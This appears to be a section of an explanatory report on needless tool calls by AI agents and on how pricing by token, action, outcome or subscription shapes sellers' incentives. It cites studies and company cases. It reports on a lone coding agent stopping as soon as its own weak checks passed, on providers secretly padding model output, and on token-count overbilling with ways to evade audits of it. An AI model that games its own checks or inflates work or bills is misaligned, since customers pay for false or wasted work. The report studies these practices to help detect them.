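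Detecting a small benefit takes many runs. If a type of call raises the success rate from 90% to 91%, a researcher needs about 13,500 runs with it and another 13,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even a gain that small can easily justify a call that costs 5 cents.

### When several times the work pays off

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) give the strongest warning against judging work by its volume. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, build whole programs, either alone or with permission to start subagents, and measured the results with tests the agent couldn't see. The table gives averages over 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench, with all costs calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.

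| Model and benchmark | Tests passed alone | Tests passed with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

On atlas, a hard task that involves rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. A supervisor might decide from the averages above that most of the extra work was needless, but a rule against runs that cost three times the usual amount could have stopped the work that produced this improvement.

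The lone agent's main fault was stopping too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of its runs on hard tasks, and every one ended right after one of the agent's own checks passed. On another database tool, those checks had never connected to a database. Agents with subagents ran more tests comparing their program with the original, so some of the activity that looked excessive was testing the lone agent should have done too.

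On atlas, Lyu and colleagues got most of the benefit of subagents for less money by adding one sentence to the lone agent's instructions. It told the agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing its own, and the score rose to 75%. Across 16 hard tasks, the sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average by 6.7 points at 50% higher cost, while subagents raised it by 8.8 points at 275% higher cost. The sentence's median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for much of its average gain. Whether the subagents' work on atlas was needless therefore depends on the alternative. It was well worth doing compared with stopping at 47%, but a better instruction would have made most of it unnecessary.

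The right amount of work also changes with the model. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% of the atlas tests alone, and subagents added only 2 points. A supervisor also can't learn much from a single comparison, because two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same setup differed by about 7 points on average. On 10 of the 30 ProgramBench tasks, subagents helped in one comparison and hurt in another.

### Limits that don't need a perfect test

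A company can limit what an agent does without knowing whether each call is needed. The simplest way is to cap the number of calls. *CARE-PO* set a hard limit of 20. The untrained smaller model reached it in 15.6% of its attempts and got almost all of those wrong, so the limit mostly stopped attempts that were already failing.

When the prompt stated a budget, the same model's calls rose slightly, from 8.26 to 8.50 per question, and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes a better method, Probe&Prefill, which cut calls by 38% while accuracy fell by only 1.7%.

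The evidence for blocking duplicate calls is less direct. Wang and colleagues penalised duplicates during training but did not block them during use. An experiment by Yin shows how a crude block can make an agent fail. The agent had to choose one of two keys and open a door, and the software allowed one call per response. In 11 of 24 sessions with a locked door, the agent tried to inspect both keys in one response. The software rejected the request and ended the session with the door still shut. A safer block would return the stored result of the earlier call and let the agent continue, but would exempt calls that failed or whose results may have changed.

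Requiring approval before costly or irreversible actions is so far mostly advice. He et al. suggest that their detectors could trigger a request for confirmation or undo a step, but didn't test how well this works. Approval alone is weak protection, since Venturino's customers approved nearly every trade without knowing what it cost. Anyone approving an agent's actions needs to see what the next action will cost and the total so far.

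The case for reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on volume also rests on evidence from brokerage, where supervisors at firms such as Reid & Rudiger profited from the trading they were meant to check. This is a good reason to separate reviewing trades from profiting from them, but it isn't experimental evidence. If the reviewer is an AI, the developer should also make sure the reviewer's training reward doesn't rise with the number of calls it approves.

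### An experiment without a reference chain

Researchers could measure how well these tests work without a reference chain by using tasks that have one and hiding it from the detectors. They would train copies of one model on the same tasks, giving some copies no reward per call, others a small reward and the rest a large one. Any consistent increase in calls over the copies with no reward per call would be churning, because only that reward differed. Each detector would estimate the excess and identify the calls responsible, using logs that don't show which copy produced them.

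The hidden reference chain would show whether some individual calls were needless, but it lists only what a task requires, so researchers who relied on it alone would count a sensible second check as waste. The researchers would therefore also rerun tasks in an environment that resets, blocking one type of call at a time and pooling thousands of runs to detect small benefits. Many of the tasks should resemble the supplier search, where a careful check usually finds nothing.

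They would then have to train the agents against the best detector and measure that detector's accuracy again. Cheng and colleagues' repetition detector became little use once their model learned to repeat itself in different words.

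## Whether the customer's price changes what the agent does

A customer who can't tell needless calls from useful ones has to rely partly on the seller to limit the needless ones. How hard the seller tries may depend on what the customer pays for. In late 2026, companies sell agents in four main ways: by the token, by the action, by the resolved case and by flat subscription.

### What each price rewards

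Most developers of language models charge by the token. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the price at tens of dollars per million tokens for the strongest reasoning models. Tool calls add to the bill because the model writes each call and reads each result as tokens.

Salesforce, whose software keeps companies' customer records, offers several ways to pay. *Agentforce Pricing* lists 10 cents for an action such as looking up an order, $2 for a whole conversation, and $125 a month for an employee's unmetered use. A sample bill on that page, for a technician who schedules appointments, includes five actions per appointment. Two of them are the same search for free times, the second marked "2nd Time". At 600 appointments a month, the repeated search accounts for $60 of a $300 bill. The second search may well be useful, since the first set of times might not suit anyone,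 but Salesforce earns the same 10 cents either way.

Salesforce defends this price by arguing that the price should depend on the job, as when a lawyer charges $300 an hour and a teenager mows lawns for $30. But its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2025) sets one rate for every standard action, hard or trivial, and a higher rate for voice actions. The bill therefore depends more on the number of actions than on their difficulty.

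Intercom and HubSpot sell agents that answer questions from a business's customers. Intercom charges the business $0.99 for each resolved conversation, however many steps the agent took, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 for every conversation to charging $0.50 for each resolved one. HubSpot reports that its agent resolves 65% of conversations. At that rate, 100 conversations that used to bring in $100 now bring in $32.50.

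| What the customer pays for | Example | What the seller gains from a needless tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Tens of dollars per million | The price of the extra tokens, minus the cost of running the model |
| Actions | Salesforce, $0.10 each | 10 cents, minus the cost of the action |
| Resolved cases | Intercom, $0.99; HubSpot, $0.50 | Nothing, and it bears the cost |
| Flat subscription | Salesforce, $125 per user per month | Nothing, and it bears the cost |

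A seller paid by the case still benefits from a check that makes payment more likely, but often the customer can benefit far more. Suppose a check costs the seller 2 cents and raises the chance of a resolution by 1 percentage point. At $0.99 per case, the check earns the seller about 1 cent, so the seller loses money on it. If a resolution is worth $20 to the customer, the same check is worth 20 cents to them. Charging by the case or by subscription therefore removes the motive to pad the work but gives the seller a reason to do too little, much like the yearly fee that leads to reverse churning.

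### How a price reaches the agent

A seller can pass the effect of its price on to the agent through default settings, step limits, prompts and training.

Default settings matter because many customers never change them. When a business uses up its allowance of resolved cases at Zendesk, another seller of customer-service software, the agent keeps working by default and Zendesk bills for the excess, though the business can choose to pause the agent instead. The default doesn't make the agent take needless steps, but it removes a point at which somebody might have stopped the agent. Pricing also affects a seller's incentives when it sets a limit on steps. A seller that charges a flat fee has reason to set the limit low because it pays for every call the agent makes, while a seller paid by the call loses revenue each time the limit stops a run.

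Prompts and training can change behaviour much more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, examined how far a dishonest provider could lengthen a model's answers. They tested four open models with five methods, including a hidden instruction, a rewritten question and extra training. Every method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. A customer would have received a correct but long-winded answer and a much larger bill.

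In Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* (2026), Intercom says that charging only for successful outcomes redirected its product decisions, model improvements and sales conversations. It says it shipped improvements faster "because every failure was measured in lost revenue". Intercom is promoting its own pricing and gives no figures from before and after the change, but its account is still good evidence that a price can influence what a firm chooses to improve.

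### Billing for tokens the model never produced

A provider paid by the token can also overcharge without changing the agent's work, for example by reporting "Morocco" as three tokens instead of one. The provider gains because each false token adds to the bill but requires no extra computation. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) worked out how much a provider could gain this way without raising suspicion.

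Velasco and colleagues assumed that the provider has to publish the probability the model gave to each token, because this would make it easy to catch a provider that split every word into letters. They also assumed top-p sampling, a common setting under which the model chooses each token from the smallest set of likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If a provider reports a token from outside that set, the customer can dispute the bill.

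A provider can overcharge without finding the longest split that passes this check, a problem that is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case. It can split a few tokens, check whether the result looks plausible, and report the true tokens if it doesn't. With a small Llama model, a provider using this shortcut could overcharge by up to 11.2% when *p* was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90. These figures come from a setting that makes the model's choices unusually random, which developers sometimes want for creative writing.

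A provider that charges by the character gains nothing from reporting a false split, because "Morocco" has seven characters however it is split. Velasco and colleagues prove that only character-based pricing has this property when the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens. The provider's profit then varies between answers, because some text needs more tokens per character, but the provider can keep the same average profit. If tokens average four characters, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters.

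This doesn't protect customers from genuine padding. If the model writes twice as much text, the bill doubles under either price.

For providers that still charge by the token, Artola Velasco and colleagues designed an audit. The auditor sends a series of prompts and, for each answer, estimates how many tokens the model would normally use to write that text. Subtracting the estimate from the reported number gives the excess, *E*. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each answer multiplies it by

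1 + λ*E*,

where λ is a small fixed weight. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the provider. An honest provider's excess averages zero, so its score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 1 in 20.

With the weight of 0.07 that the researchers used for the Llama model, a provider that adds three tokens per answer multiplies its score by about 1.21 each time. Ignoring random variation, the score would pass 20 after 16 answers, or after about 45 if the provider added one token per answer. In the experiments, the audit caught the dishonest providers within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one in 150 trials on each of three models. However, all of these providers were simulated, and the auditor needs the model's own probabilities, which a company with a private model may refuse to share.

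Hoque and colleagues found that a provider could evade this audit and add about 51% to the total by mixing inflated reports with deflated ones. The problem is worse for reasoning models, because many providers charge for reasoning that the customer never sees. One audit checks whether the hidden reasoning, which the provider submits, is relevant to the answer. A provider could submit repeated copies of genuine reasoning, turn a $100 bill into one of about $1,569, and still pass. Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit can't be reliable if the audited company supplies the evidence, and they recommend independent evidence, such as having a third party rerun the task.

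Some evidence suggests that real bills can be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found billing deviations of up to 62.8% at commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models.

### Whether sellers make agents do more

No published case appears to show a seller making an agent take more actions in order to earn more. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested 15 live services that sell access to language models. They added an instruction that normally makes a model write much more. The instruction has less effect if a service has already lengthened its answers, because they have less room to grow. Seven of the 15 services showed this weaker effect.

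False alarms alone probably don't explain that result. On four open models, where the researchers knew which answers were padded, the test averaged an 85% detection rate, with a false alarm rate below 2%. At 2%, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 15 honest services. But a live service may differ from those models in other ways, and its operator may have asked for thorough answers because customers like them. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens the output, even one meant to improve it, so the test can't establish a motive. It also measures answer length, not the number of tool calls.

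Sellers have reasons besides subscriptions not to pad the work. Computing capacity is scarce, and Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that GitHub Copilot and Anthropic have begun limiting less profitable individual users so that they can serve businesses. Such a seller could use the capacity that padding would take up for another customer's useful work. Developers also work to make models do less, as Moonshot did with Toggle and Cursor did with its penalty on effort.

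Competition should help too, because a seller whose agent finishes the job with half the tokens can charge less. But this works only if customers compare the cost of a finished task. If they compare prices per token, a dishonest provider can halve its price, report twice as many tokens and earn the same from each answer. Velasco and colleagues point out that the lower price would also attract customers from an honest rival. A provider could do the same by actually generating the extra tokens, although it would then have to pay to compute them.

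The price per token is already a poor guide to the bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that agents have tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token collapsed. The increase doesn't imply padding, since the agents are also doing more work.

Sellers seem more likely to neglect waste than to pad usage deliberately. If a defect makes an agent repeat its searches, a seller paid by the token loses revenue by fixing it and can give the fix a low priority. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on an AI coding tool in one weekend through an account he had set to refill automatically. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, that the agent's own mistakes often use up the money and that there is "no refund button".

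### A bill that nobody can predict

Yaron Schneider makes the best-developed case against charging by the action in *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents*, a September 2026 blog post from the Agentic AI Foundation. The post is about platforms for "durable execution", software that saves an agent's progress and resumes the work after a crash. His argument has little to do with sellers' motives.

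Schneider accepts that charging by the action suits basic cloud services. A developer can read code that queries a database and estimate how many queries it will make. But an agent may call one tool on one run and fifteen on the next, and the developer often can't see the retries and restarts that the agent's harness adds. If another company's server fails, the retries can increase the bill even though the customer has asked for nothing new.

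Schneider proposes charging for each agent execution, meaning a whole task from start to finish. In the post's example, 500,000 executions generate 84 million billable actions, or 168 per execution. A manager can plan for the number of executions but would struggle to explain the number of actions. Schneider would still allow a higher price for executions that run for a long time or use many tools, so the customer would again pay partly for activity.

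The argument has a consequence for needless action, although the post doesn't mention it. A platform that absorbs the cost of retries gains by making them rarer, while one that charges for them makes the customer pay for its own unreliability.

### Who decides that a case is resolved

Charging for results would solve the problem if the customer and the seller agreed on what counts as a result. In practice, the seller writes the definition. HubSpot gives its definition in *Understand the customer agent*, Zendesk gives its latest one in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), and Atlassian, another software company, gives its own in *About customer service agent resolutions*.

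| Seller | When a case counts as resolved | Is silence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | The shopper confirms it, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Yes |
| HubSpot | The agent cites a source or performs an action, and the shopper doesn't trigger a handover to a person within 72 hours | Yes |
| Zendesk | Further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory | No |
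| Atlassian | The agent gives a complete answer without a handover, and an AI judge rates the case resolved | No |

Silence is weak evidence that an agent has solved a problem, because a shopper who has given up is as quiet as one who is satisfied. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* gives the example of a shopper who abandons a furniture retailer's agent and buys from a competitor, which the retailer's contract counts as a success. In 2024, a Zendesk customer commenting on the company's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* asked why conversations that were "clearly not resolved" had counted as resolved once the user left. Zendesk now reports "contained" cases, which simply ended without a person's help, separately from "verified" ones, and bills only for the latter.

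Sher acknowledges that Intercom charges when a shopper leaves frustrated with an answer, unless the agent detects the frustration and hands over to a person. If the shopper later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge. HubSpot is stricter with the business. After 72 hours, neither negative feedback nor a request for a person changes the result. Before then, a staff member taking over a failing conversation doesn't by itself prevent the charge.

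According to Intercom's article in Built In, the finance app Rocket Money handles more than 60,000 support conversations a month, and the agent resolves 68% of them at $0.99 each. That comes to about $40,000 a month. If a tenth of those users had in fact given up, Rocket Money would be paying about $4,000 a month for failures, and might lose some of the users as well.

These definitions also give the seller a reason to let the agent keep a case it should pass to a person. Suppose the agent doesn't know the answer, but 30% of shoppers would leave without responding after another vague reply. That reply earns Intercom about 30 cents on average, while an ordinary handover earns nothing. Intercom also has a reason to let the agent guess rather than ask the shopper to clarify, because when the shopper doesn't respond, it charges for a guessed answer but not for a question.

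Intercom has since expanded its billing from resolutions to "outcomes", which include handovers that the business has set up in advance. These handovers also cost $0.99, so Intercom no longer loses the fee when its agent passes on such a case, but the business pays for work that its own staff must finish. In sales, Intercom charges $9.99 when the agent judges a prospect worth pursuing and $0.99 when it rejects one, so a lenient judgement earns about ten times as much. HubSpot charges $1 for each recommended lead, whether or not that person ever buys.

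None of this shows that Intercom or HubSpot has tuned an agent to exploit its own definition. Intercom's agent hands over by default, without charge, when a shopper asks for a person or shows frustration, and businesses can add their own rules. But a firm that improves its product by watching the number of paid outcomes may favour changes that leave more shoppers silent, without anyone intending it. A business could check for this by counting how many of its silent shoppers soon get in touch again by phone or email, though the count would miss those who went to a competitor.

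### Tokenmaxxing

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence that rewarding AI activity produces needless activity comes from companies that buy AI. In early 2026, several large firms treated heavy AI use as a sign of a productive employee, and staff responded by using as many tokens as they could, a practice that became known as *tokenmaxxing*.

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that compared the usage of more than 85,000 staff. It listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which Gergely calculates would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's listed prices and probably more than $100 million after discounts. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder. Engineers told Gergely that the top-ranked users were producing throwaway work, and that careless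 AI-written code had contributed to some outages.

A Microsoft engineer described more deliberate methods. The engineer asked an AI about code that the documentation already explained, even though this took ten times as long as looking it up. The engineer also had the AI build prototypes of features just to throw them away. The aim was to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to win a contest.

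At Salesforce, one tool showed staff a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two coding products, and another showed them what their colleagues spent. Many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even though nobody has found more useful work for the AI to do.

Amazon told employees that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching it anyway, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the company's leaderboard, including one whose managers had complained that the employee used AI too little.

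In these cases the employee received the reward, and the agent did what it was told. Training the agent better would have made little difference, because the user wanted the needless work. The evidence has gaps, since much of it comes from a few unnamed employees and nobody has measured how much of the activity was waste. One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted the extra activity as training data for its own coding model, in which case some of it may have been useful.

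*Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that tokenmaxxing raised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI. Sellers paid by the token could therefore profit from needless work without changing their agents.

Most of the reversals came when the bills arrived. Meta took its leaderboard down within days of the first press report. Amazon closed its own, saying it had achieved its purpose, and a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber spent its whole AI budget for the year in about four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month. AT&T and Walmart have also imposed limits, according to Constantin.

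A monthly cap limits the damage but doesn't separate good uses from bad ones. An employee can still waste $1,400 under Uber's cap, while a colleague with a large, worthwhile job may run out of money halfway through. Shopify, which had a leaderboard as early as 2025, is more selective. It renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the heaviest users what they are building. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off access until that person confirms the work was deliberate. Thawar told Gergely that this has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems.
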